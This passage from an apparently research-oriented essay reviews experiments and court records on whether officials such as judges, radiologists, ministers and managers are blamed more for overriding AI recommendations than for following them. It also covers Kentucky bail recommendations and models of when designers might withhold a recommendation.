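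Kornowicz and colleagues modelled their work on earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, which found larger effects of going against a norm. In those experiments, a norm in favour of algorithms reversed people's usual aversion to them. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the questions used to measure regret, or from the higher stakes in Bogard and Shu's medical and sports scenarios. Evacuations also have high stakes, so the weak result from the consulting firm may understate the effect of a norm in government.

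### What would make the recommendation the default

The case for treating a recommendation as the default is strongest when it triggers an evacuation order automatically. Ritov and Baron's experiments suggest that people will react strongly if a minister cancels the order and the result is bad, even if the minister only meant to keep things as they were.

When an AI system only advises, observers are most likely to treat its recommendation as the default if it matches usual practice, if the institution has relied on the system for years, and if they learn what it recommended. Long use alone may not be enough. In the consulting experiment, everyone else's use of AI did little to make the alternative look worse, and the German public gave more weight to usual practice than to an AI that the hospital already used routinely.

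The answer for Version B therefore depends on what the ministry usually does. If it usually evacuates people, a minister who leaves them at home has gone against both practice and the AI, and can defend the decision only as an omission. If it usually keeps people at home, a minister who does the same is following practice and taking no action, so any extra blame can come only from the AI's recommendation.

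The doctor experiments give a rough idea of how large its effect might be, because they let us compare two doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm, one with the AI's backing and one without. Among US adults, the difference was about 0.7 standard deviations in 2020 and about 0.25 in 2023. Among German adults in 2023, it averaged only about 0.1.

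## Whether people blame officials more for overriding

Readers of the cancer stories judged whether a doctor's decision was reasonable. Testing the argument about officials requires comparing cases in which an official makes the same decision, with the same terrible result, either with an algorithm's support or against its advice. Ozer and colleagues ran this test with a judge as the official.

### A judge and a drunk driver

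In their story, a judge must choose between prison and probation for a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge grants probation, and the defendant drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. A law enforcement professional who had spent more than 20 years evaluating defendants for judges helped develop the story. It is close to Surden's scenario, which the researchers did not know of when they designed theirs.

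The first study had seven versions. In one, the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The judge followed the advice when it was probation and overrode it when it was prison. Each participant read one version and rated how much blame the judge deserved. The results below are on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers preregistered the prediction that following the algorithm would bring less blame than deciding alone, and that overriding it would bring more.

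The study used two samples matched to the US population, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Participants blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 6 points more than a judge who decided alone, as predicted, but they also blamed a judge who followed it about 9 points more. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, and the source of the advice (the algorithm, the probation officer or both) made no significant difference either. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. The advice also didn't affect whether they would vote for the judge.

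The second study, run in March 2022 with 1,423 people, used only the three most important versions: no advice, algorithm followed and algorithm overridden. Blame was again slightly higher in the two versions with advice than in the one without, but neither increase was statistically significant. Blame again did not differ significantly between following and overriding.

### How much the result rules out

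A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The published figures allow a rough check, since they imply a standard deviation of about 32 points for ratings in the first study. If the seven groups were equal in size, each had about 395 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points less blame for overriding to about 2 points more.

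The experiments on harmful acts and omissions found a typical gap of 0.45 standard deviations, which would be about 14 points on this scale. A penalty of that size for overriding is therefore very unlikely in this story. A penalty of 1 or 2 points is possible, but it would hardly change an official's decision. Suppose an official loses 50 points for every failure and gains 50 for every success. If a failed override loses them 52 points instead, they need to be 50.5% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it, rather than 50%. If they gain only 10 points for a success, the threshold is still only about 51%.

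The result is also striking because people had good reason to blame the overriding judge more. In the story, that judge rejected a recommendation of prison that turned out to be right, yet received no more blame than a judge who followed a wrong recommendation.

One explanation is that two reactions cancelled out. Some people may have blamed the overriding judge for ignoring good advice, while others blamed the compliant judge for relying on bad advice. The second study tested for both reactions.

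### Trust in experts and abdication

Ozer and colleagues asked participants how much they distrusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge decided alone, trust in experts made almost no difference to blame. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting participants blamed the judge about 17% less than the least trusting, though this pattern was weaker and may be due to chance.

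Only people with the highest trust in experts, a minority of the sample, blamed a judge more for overriding the advice than for deciding alone. Most of the others seem to have thought that a judge could reasonably reject the advice. Trust in experts is correlated with education, politics and much else, so it may not be the cause of the difference. But the split suggests that overriding is less risky for an elected judge whose voters distrust experts than for an appointed judge whose career depends on people who trust experts highly.

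Participants also said whose judgment the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. When the judge followed the algorithm, they were more likely to think the judge should have been more involved, and those who thought so assigned more blame. This was true across the whole sample, not just among people who trust experts. In their comments, participants often stressed that judges should use their own judgment, with remarks such as "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that the view that the judge should have been more involved explains about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm.

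That percentage is a share of only a small amount of extra blame. The estimated effect of perceived abdication was 1.7 points out of 100. Ozer and colleagues warn that, in this kind of analysis, an unmeasured influence can make another factor look like a cause, and that their estimate was not very robust. Participants answered the questions about judgment after learning of the pedestrian's death, so some may have been angry with the judge first and then decided that the judge should have relied less on the machine.

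### What the judge's story leaves out

The algorithm in the story gave advice, and nothing suggested that the court normally followed it. Participants also didn't learn what judges usually do with repeat drunk drivers. The story therefore lacked most of what would make people treat a recommendation as the default. It is good evidence about a new advisory tool but poor evidence about an evacuation order that goes out automatically or a score that a court has relied on for ten years.

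The harm also always came from releasing someone, so the story can't show how people would react to a judge who overrode a recommendation of probation and jailed someone needlessly. It can't show whether a judge gets credit for a successful override either, so it leaves open whether officials will tend to follow recommendations or override them.

People other than voters also judge officials. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that formal reviews of judges' performance look at the reasoning in their written opinions, which would probably have to address any departure from recommended practice. Reviewers are not supposed to consider how a case turned out, but they often know more about it than the judge did at the time. An override that voters would forgive could still count against a judge in a review.

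The data come from 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Reactions may have changed as people became used to AI, but it isn't clear in which direction. In the cancer experiments, US adults gave the AI's advice less weight in 2023 than in 2020.

### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Experiments about radiologists produced a very different result. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

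The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system makes mistakes.

In the brain case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did. When the AI had found it and the radiologist had not, nearly 75% did. Bernstein calls this extra liability an "AI penalty" and was surprised by its size.

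The protection from agreeing with the AI is much less certain than the penalty for contradicting it, because a fall from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarise the finding as no protection compared with having no AI. Even so, a radiologist who misses a bleed is in a far better position if the AI missed it too than if the AI flagged it, and that is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to accept the AI's finding.

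Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when told that the AI makes mistakes. Some jurors learned the system's false omission rate, which is the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleeding, knowing this rate cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Brown University reports that people who knew the AI could be wrong also had more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicted it. Bernstein suspects that many jurors otherwise think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

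A follow-up suggests the radiologist's own effort matters about as much. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about an emergency patient whose brain scan the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient was given a blood thinner. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

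The mistake, the AI's warning and the injury were the same in both versions, but the second look reduced liability by about 22 percentage points, nearly as much as the AI penalty had added in the first study. This suggests that a record of having taken the AI's warning seriously could protect officials who override it. A minister who asks the engineers to check the wall again before rejecting the AI's advice might face much less blame than one who dismisses it at once.

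As in the cancer experiments, omission bias in the physical sense can't explain the penalty, because the radiologist failed to act whether or not the AI found the bleeding. Jurors may have treated the AI's finding as the default, or as proof that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleeding.

### Paying to punish people who ignore advice

Both sets of experiments asked for opinions about invented people. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* used real people and real money. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by either a person or GPT-4, that urged the selfish or the generous option. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then pay to punish the decision-makers. They could spend up to 20 points, and the decision-maker lost three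 points for each one spent.

People spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish decision-makers who had received no advice, 4.33 punishing those who had followed an AI's selfish advice, and 6.03 punishing those who had ignored an AI's generous advice. The figures for human advice were almost the same. The 1.7-point gap between ignoring the AI and following it cost the decision-maker about 20 pence out of £4.

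Much of that gap presumably comes from the content of the advice. Someone who keeps all the money after a plea for generosity has rejected a moral appeal as well as a recommendation. But people also spent more points punishing generous decision-makers who had ignored an AI's selfish advice (2.21) than punishing those who had followed its generous advice (1.74). The first group had done nothing obviously wrong apart from ignoring the AI, so there may be a small penalty for going against advice as such, of around half a point out of 20.

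The design probably makes people more sensitive to the advice, because each participant judged all ten combinations of advice and behavior and answered questions about the advice before every decision. Voters rarely get such clear reminders. The game also resembles an official overriding an AI for personal gain more than one misjudging a storm.

The three experiments that compare following, overriding and having no advice give different patterns.

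| Decision and measure | AI followed | No AI or advice | AI overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge releases a drunk driver, first study: change in blame, out of 100 | +9 | 0 | +6 |
| Radiologist misses a brain bleed: jurors who side with the patient | 50% | 56% | Nearly 75% |
| Player keeps all the money: points spent on punishment, out of 20 | 4.33 | 5.41 | 6.03 |

### Whether following the AI lowers blame

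Even if people never blamed officials more for overriding an AI, officials could still have a reason to follow it if people blamed them less for doing so. Two studies suggest that people do blame someone who follows an AI less, at least compared with someone who decides alone.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary on an MIT website, covers decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and health care whose results suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, by about as much as when a person had given advice, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in such decisions.

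That seems to contradict the experiments on the judge, where following the algorithm gave no protection. The kind of harm may explain the difference. When a decision looks racist, people want to know whether the person who made it is prejudiced, and a biased algorithm is another possible explanation. Nobody suspects the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die, so following the algorithm can't help by removing that suspicion. If this is right, following an AI would help an official most when people suspect bias or favoritism, and least when they suspect poor judgment.

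*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) found a larger reduction. Liu and Li asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a legal decision that proved inappropriate because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated separately, from 1 to 7, how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were.

| Role of the AI | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
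|---|---|---|
| Finds and organizes documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends a decision that the reviewer can change or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis, while the reviewer checks for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The middle row comes closest to an official with an AI adviser. Participants rated the reviewer there more than a point less responsible than one who used the AI only to find documents, but still more responsible than the AI. Liu and Li point out that the reviewer's authority and opportunities to step in changed along with the AI's role, so we can't tell from the figures which of these mattered. The study's records are also incomplete, and it is unclear why 18 people who began recruitment did not end up in the final sample.

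Neither study included anyone who overrode the AI. People may also assign less responsibility to someone who consults an AI and then rejects its advice, perhaps because consulting it looks careful. In that case, officials would be held less responsible for consulting the AI, and following its advice would not reduce their responsibility further.

### Why the judge and the radiologist differ

The gap between the judge and the radiologist is too large to attribute to chance or to how the researchers asked the question. A yes-or-no verdict can exaggerate a modest change of opinion, since a small shift may change the verdicts of many undecided jurors. But if jurors' opinions follow a bell curve, moving from 50% to 75% takes a shift of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For the judge, the largest penalty reasonably consistent with the data is around a twentieth of a standard deviation.

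The best explanation is probably that a correct AI is stronger evidence of carelessness in the radiologist's case than in the judge's. The bleeding was already on the scan, so the AI's finding shows that it was possible to see. A high risk score doesn't show that a crime was coming, since many defendants with high scores never reoffend, and a judge could release one of them for good reasons and be unlucky. This explanation also fits the effect of the error rates, because the AI's finding was weaker proof that the radiologist had been careless once jurors knew that the AI was sometimes wrong.

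Blame may also depend on usual practice. People probably think a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning about bleeding has failed to provide ordinary care, but they may have no clear idea of the usual sentence for a repeat drunk driver. In the cancer experiments, US adults judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice mainly when that advice was standard care.

Two other differences could matter, though nobody has tested them. The drunk driver is an obvious person to blame for the pedestrian's death, so the algorithm's advice may have less effect on how much people blame the judge. People also seem to want judges to decide for themselves, while patients may be happy for a radiologist to defer to a better detector.

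The minister in the storm could resemble either the radiologist or the judge. If the AI finds a crack in the sea wall on an inspection photograph and the minister ignores it, an inquiry can publish the photograph after the wall fails, and the minister is in the radiologist's position. If the AI has only put the chance of a flood at 15%, the minister is closer to the judge, because the wall would have held 85 times out of 100. On this view, officials risk the most blame when they override an AI that reports a fact anyone can check afterwards.

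### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment could use the storm, because everyone finds out whether the wall held, whatever the minister decided. The minister either evacuates the town or leaves people at home, and the flood either comes or doesn't, which gives four combinations, two of them successes. For each combination, some participants would read that the AI had recommended the minister's choice, some that it had recommended the opposite, and some that there was no AI. Each participant should read only one of these 12 versions.

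Eight more versions would repeat the ones with an AI, except that the recommendation would take effect automatically at six o'clock unless the minister cancelled it. Comparing these with the advisory versions would show whether people blame the minister more for overriding a recommendation when it really is the default.

All participants would rate the minister on one scale from strong blame to strong credit. The researchers could then put the average ratings into the formula for the override threshold. Participants should rate the AI separately, so that blaming it doesn't force them to excuse the minister. They should also say whether they would vote for the minister, since a change in blame matters less to politicians if it doesn't lose them votes.

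Measuring the threshold means comparing four groups instead of two, which requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 780 people per version, or nearly 16,000 for all 20. They would also need to repeat the experiment with a second story, because the cases of the judge and the radiologist show how much can depend on the details.

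A further test would separate the recommendation's role as a default from its role as evidence. Suppose the ministry's form shows one of the two options at random until the AI has processed the forecast. The AI breaks down before it can do so, and the minister knows that the option shown was picked at random. If the minister chooses the other option and people still assign extra blame when it fails, they must be reacting to the departure from the default. If the extra blame disappears, then people who blame officials more for overriding a real recommendation are blaming them for ignoring good evidence.

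## Whether decision-makers avoid overriding recommendations

Officials can only respond to the blame they expect, which may be more or less than they would actually receive. People who read about the drunk driver blamed the judge about equally for following the algorithm and for overriding it, but a real judge might still be afraid to override an algorithm. Records of how officials respond to recommendations are therefore a separate test of the argument.

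### A model of the fear of a failed override

McLaughlin and Spiess work out how such a fear would affect decisions. As before, E is the loss from a needless evacuation and F is the loss from a flood with people at home. After a failed override, the minister feels an extra loss of e for a needless evacuation or f for a flood.

| Result | AI recommended staying | AI recommended evacuation |
|---|---|---|
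| Needless evacuation | E + e | E |
| Flood with people at home | F | F + f |
| Right decision | 0 | 0 |

Without a recommendation, the minister evacuates when the chance of a flood is above E / (E + F). Fear of a failed override changes that threshold:

- After advice to stay, it is (E + e) / (E + F + e).
- After advice to evacuate, it is E / (E + F + f).

The thresholds of 18% and 5% in the first storm calculation come from these formulas, with e equal to E and f equal to F.

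A recommendation gives the minister information about the flood, which improves the decision, but it also moves the threshold, which makes the decision worse for the town. An example adapted from McLaughlin and Spiess shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the minister and the AI each have a different piece of evidence, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The flood comes if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Both mistakes do equal harm, and the AI recommends evacuation when its number is above one half.

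| Minister | Recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Has no AI | – | 25% |
| Has the AI and no fear of overriding it | 25% | 12.5% |
| Feels a failed override three times as strongly as other mistakes | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Never overrides the AI | 0% | 25% |

The fearful minister in the third row needs to be 75% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it, and so loses a quarter of its benefit. The minister who never overrides it loses the whole benefit, because the AI alone is no more accurate here than the minister alone. If the AI had weaker evidence than the minister, this second minister would do better without it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that a recommendation can make decisions worse than they would be without one.

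The extra loss applies only to mistakes, so an official who is certain that the AI is wrong will override it however large that loss is. McLaughlin and Spiess also expect people with less experience, or less information about a case, to depend more on the recommendation. A minister in the first week of the job would depend on it more than the engineer who has inspected the wall for 20 years.

### When a designer should withhold a recommendation

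McLaughlin and Spiess find that if ministers are mainly afraid of ignoring advice to evacuate, the designer should usually have the system give that advice less often. Some towns that the AI would evacuate if it made the decision itself would then get advice to stay, and the minister would be freer to use other evidence about them.

A second remedy is to let the system answer "don't know". In the worked example, if the AI makes no recommendation when its number is in the middle third, wrong decisions fall from 15.6% to 9.7% for the fearful minister and from 12.5% to 8.3% for the minister without fear. Both gain because three possible answers carry more information than two. The fearful minister gains more because he or she has no recommendation to defy in the middle third, and so uses the right threshold there. The best design for the fearful minister withholds the recommendation slightly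 more often, in about 38% of cases.

If the AI can give a neutral answer, a designer can always find a system that does at least as well as the human alone or the AI alone. This result assumes officials feel no extra loss after a neutral answer. A ministry would have to make sure that an inquiry didn't treat "don't know" as a hint that the minister should have been cautious.

Withholding a recommendation can help even when it means withholding information. Suppose the system shows a precise risk score and the minister reads a recommendation into it. Hiding the scores closest to the threshold would only hurt a minister who doesn't fear blame for overriding. A minister who does may gain more from being free to decide than they lose from not seeing the score, since a score close to the threshold is weak evidence of which option is better.

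If officials already see the full risk score and agree with the designer about how bad each mistake is, an explicit recommendation can only distort their decisions. But if they disagree about the harms, the designer may want that distortion. A legislature that thinks judges are too harsh could use recommendations to make them more lenient, as Kentucky did in 2011.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

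The Kentucky study by Albright is the best evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when it gives no new information about risk. Kentucky's algorithm was a checklist of 12 questions, which McKay reproduces. Another pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours after the defendant arrived in jail, an official telephoned a judge and could tell the judge the risk level but not the score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money bail.

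On June 8, 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the scoring method stayed the same. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

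If recommendations matter only because they convey risk, this law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If following a recommendation makes a mistake less harmful to the judge, judges should have set lenient bail more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright used two methods to test these predictions on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

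The first method, called differences-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Lenient bail became more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants when the law took effect, with no similar change for high-risk defendants. The difference was 15 percentage points, about a 50% increase from a starting rate of 31%. The two groups had not been diverging before the law, though Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

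The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants just under and just over the line between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, being just under the line raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation can't explain all of that increase, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and people just over the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when being just under the line raised the chance by 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier figure gives an effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation, or roughly 40% of the 16% lenient bail rate among people who scored 14.

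### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

The law also made discussing the risk level compulsory rather than optional, which could bias both comparisons. If some judges were hearing the level for the first time, part of the apparent effect of the recommendation would come from the prediction instead.

Albright estimated how often judges used the risk label before the law by looking at the line between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

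The remaining 20% of cases limit how much the label could have added at the line between moderate and high risk. The label's full effect there is at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), so it could have added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. From this range, Albright's final estimate is that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases.

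Albright found a similar result in a simpler check of people accused of a misdemeanor who had a score of zero. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though the label should make almost no difference, since a judge can see that such a person is low risk without an algorithm.

The main statistical weakness is the short period before the law, which makes the earlier figures imprecise. The 80% estimate is especially uncertain because the 2-point difference behind it was not statistically significant. Under the same law, police were to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests, so Albright excluded those offences. None of these problems seems large enough to account for the whole effect, which appears at every score from 0 to 13.

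### Why Kentucky's judges became more lenient

The study measured bail decisions and inferred the role of blame. Albright's model assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputation, so it represents any reason to follow a recommendation as a change in expected blame. The results are strong evidence that recommendations affect decisions in some way besides providing information about risk, but they don't identify how.

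Albright's description of the mechanism has become more cautious. In November 2024, Albright wrote that the recommendations gave judges "reputational cover" for visible mistakes such as a violent rearrest, and put the effect at 40%. The April 2025 version gives a range of 30–40% and refers to reduced liability. In the current abstract, Albright writes only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". This wording fits the evidence best because it also covers burdens unrelated to blame.

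Judges may have followed the recommendations to avoid the small effort of giving a reason on the phone. A more serious alternative is that they were obeying the legislature. The new recommendations came from a statute and showed judges that the state wanted far more people released without money bail. A judge who respects the law might comply without thinking about newspapers or elections.

Some evidence suggests that judges use the law to deflect blame. Albright cites a report that New York judges repeatedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But a legal requirement protects a judge from blame better than advice does, so the comparison with an AI recommendation is loose.

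Albright also describes a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence, and these mistakes changed the sentences judges gave. No legislature had intended the mistaken recommendations, so obedience to a legislature's actual wishes can't explain why judges followed them. But judges may not have noticed the mistakes, and so could have thought they were obeying the guidelines.

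Kentucky judges released people more often once a recommendation supported it, even though release is the choice that can visibly go wrong. A general preference for caution would have led them to release fewer people. If blame is the explanation, the judges expected the recommendation to protect them from blame for the kind of mistake they had most reason to fear.

### Immigration officers and their supervisors

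US immigration officers faced the reverse change in 2017, when the risk tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses in detention decisions stopped recommending release. Until then, it could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After the change, releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025). Officers could still have released the same people by overriding the tool, but in many cases they evidently didn't.

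The change was sudden, so a gradual hardening of attitudes probably doesn't explain it. But as Albright points out, the tool's predictions and recommendations changed at the same time, so Hausman's study can't separate their effects the way the Kentucky study does.

The ICE study provides direct evidence, which the Kentucky study lacks, that officers can meet resistance when they override a recommendation. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. An officer who expects a reversal may see no point in ordering a release, which isn't quite the same as fearing blame. Still, the finding shows that people inside an organisation can make overriding less worthwhile even if the public never hears about it. *The Human Factor*, another study of the ICE tool, found that circumstances affected how the agency implemented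 it. Officers whose supervisors distrusted the same tool might feel much less pressure to follow it.

### Judges facing re-election

Elections offer a more direct test of public blame, because judges should fear it most just before the vote. Angelova and colleagues found that compliance with recommendations to detain high-risk defendants rose briefly before elections. Their analysis, reported in the appendix, covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 and compares the 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with the 38 who were not.

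The judges may have become more severe without deferring to the algorithm. Judges also get tougher before elections when no bail algorithm is involved. *Elected Judges More Punitive Just Before Elections*, in Prison Legal News, reports on a study of 22,095 sentences for serious felonies in the 1990s. Judges close to re-election gave sentences 12 to 16 months longer, and none became more lenient. Severity is therefore enough to explain the bail result.

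A judge who became slightly stricter would start with the riskiest defendants, so detentions could rise mainly among people the algorithm recommended detaining, rather than among those it recommended releasing. A better test would compare defendants just on either side of the score at which the recommendation changes. The gap in release rates between these two groups should widen if elections make judges more deferential, while release rates should fall in both groups if elections make judges more severe.

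Rates of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) barely changed around the election, so the judges didn't use the algorithm more effectively under scrutiny. This doesn't show whether they were deferring to the algorithm or being more severe either, but it counts against the hope that public attention will teach officials when to trust an AI.

### Judges who override often

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic US city, found that overrides were neither rare nor generally good. Both findings count against the idea that judges are very afraid of overriding algorithms, because judges with that fear should override rarely and only when they have a strong reason.

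The judges went against 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. The defendants recommended for detention had the highest score on the algorithm's scale for new crimes, yet more than half of them were released before trial. This fits poorly with Surden's scenario, in which a judge is afraid to release someone with a high risk score.

Some of those releases were less clearly overrides than they look, because the study counts a defendant as released if they got out at any point before trial, including by paying money bail. A judge who set a high bail for a risky defendant may have expected them to stay in jail, and could tell critics so if the defendant paid and then committed a crime. Money bail gives judges a middle option that a minister deciding on an evacuation doesn't have.

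The recommendation still seems to have influenced decisions. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The risk score changed at the same point, so this drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

To judge overrides fairly, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges were not penalized simply for preferring to release more people. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compared them with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The study could therefore use the records of lenient judges, who released nearly everyone with low enough scores, to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

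On this measure, human overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Fear of blame can't easily explain so many poor overrides. Overconfidence is a simpler explanation, and some judges may also have wanted to show independence, as in the models of anti-herding.

However, high override rates don't prove that judges felt no pressure. A judge who disagreed with 70% of the recommendations to detain but overrode only 54% would have followed 16% despite disagreeing. Measuring avoidance directly requires knowing what each judge would have done without the recommendation, so Kentucky's before-and-after comparison is more informative than a count of overrides.

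Fear of blame can even cause overrides. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city became much more likely to detain other, apparently low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. They may have been afraid of releasing the next such person, or they may have misjudged the risk because the case was fresh in their minds. Either way, they overrode the algorithm by detaining people, which hides mistakes because no one can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

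Compliance was far from complete in Kentucky too. Lenient bail rose 15 points from 31%, so judges gave it in a little under half of the cases for which the state recommended it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but that the rate rose by only 4. Its figures count people who got out of jail, while Albright's count decisions not to require money, so the 4 and the 15 don't contradict each other. The report links the overrides to how judges get and keep their jobs. If it is right, concern about re-election made judges ignore lenient advice, which is the opposite of step 6 in the argument for following the AI.

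Judges also differ a great deal in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that judges who often follow them release more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely do. Overrides often came from judges who gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, district and previous occupation helped predict compliance, but the researchers' data left half of the variation unexplained. Fear of blame may also vary between judges, but these results suggest that many overrides are ordinary disagreements about how much each factor should count.

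Some legal professionals avoid deciding whether to override a recommendation by ignoring the tool. Dasha Pruss studied judges who resisted a sentencing tool that predicts reoffending, and a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute stresses the influence of their organisations on that resistance. A tool that nobody in the courthouse uses is unlikely to become the default, so ignoring it carries little risk. Defence lawyers can be reluctant too. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted sentences, and they describe the experiment as a failure in some respects. The software made no recommendations, so fear of wrongly overriding one can't explain the lawyers' reluctance.

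### Managers and advisers they could blame

An experiment can directly change the consequences of a mistake, whereas court records can't show what a judge was afraid of. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch varied these consequences in an experiment with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each managed an imaginary business that made walking aids and had to forecast next year's sales. An adviser, either a marketing expert or an AI system, supplied a forecast that the manager could adjust. The researchers deliberately used a poor method to produce this forecast, so managers who wanted accuracy had good reason to adjust it.

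If a forecast missed by more than 10%, the company's board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification. In half of the conditions, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged didn't have to justify anything, however wrong it was. The researchers called the adviser "blamable" in these conditions.

| Adviser | Did accepting the forecast remove the need to justify it? | Average adjustment | Average error of final forecast |
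|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

When managers could blame the human expert, they made much smaller changes to a bad forecast, and their final forecasts were slightly worse. When they could blame the AI, they corrected the forecast about as much as before, even though the rules gave them the same protection. Aschauer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that managers can't be sure their superiors will let them blame an AI.

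The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between the human and the AI just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, as did the loss of accuracy with the human expert. The researchers removed 82 of the 225 managers for failing questions about the instructions. This left only 23 managers with a blamable human and 33 with a blamable AI, compared with 43 and 44 in the other two groups. If the groups started at similar sizes, the screening removed more people from the blamable conditions, and those who remained may differ in other ways. The penalty was also mild, at 200 characters of explanation, so managers may have been avoiding a chore as much as blame.

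Managers' comfort interacting with machines also seemed to matter. When the AI could be blamed, managers who felt comfortable adjusted its forecast by 4.48%, while those who felt less comfortable adjusted it by 6.85%. Aschauer and colleagues interpret this comfort as a sign that managers saw the AI as socially competent, and so could plausibly blame it. A system that can explain its advice in conversation might therefore be easier to blame than the one in the experiment, although the researchers didn't vary how the AI communicated.

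The managers' behavior seems to conflict with that of Kentucky's judges, who changed their decisions after an algorithm-based recommendation. The difference may be who endorsed the advice. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice could pass to the legislature, which had written the recommendation into law. The managers with an AI adviser had no such human institution to blame, only the AI. If so, a minister would be more reluctant to override an AI system if parliament or the prime minister had publicly endorsed its recommendations than if the ministry had bought it from a software company.

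## Whether blame outweighs credit for political leaders

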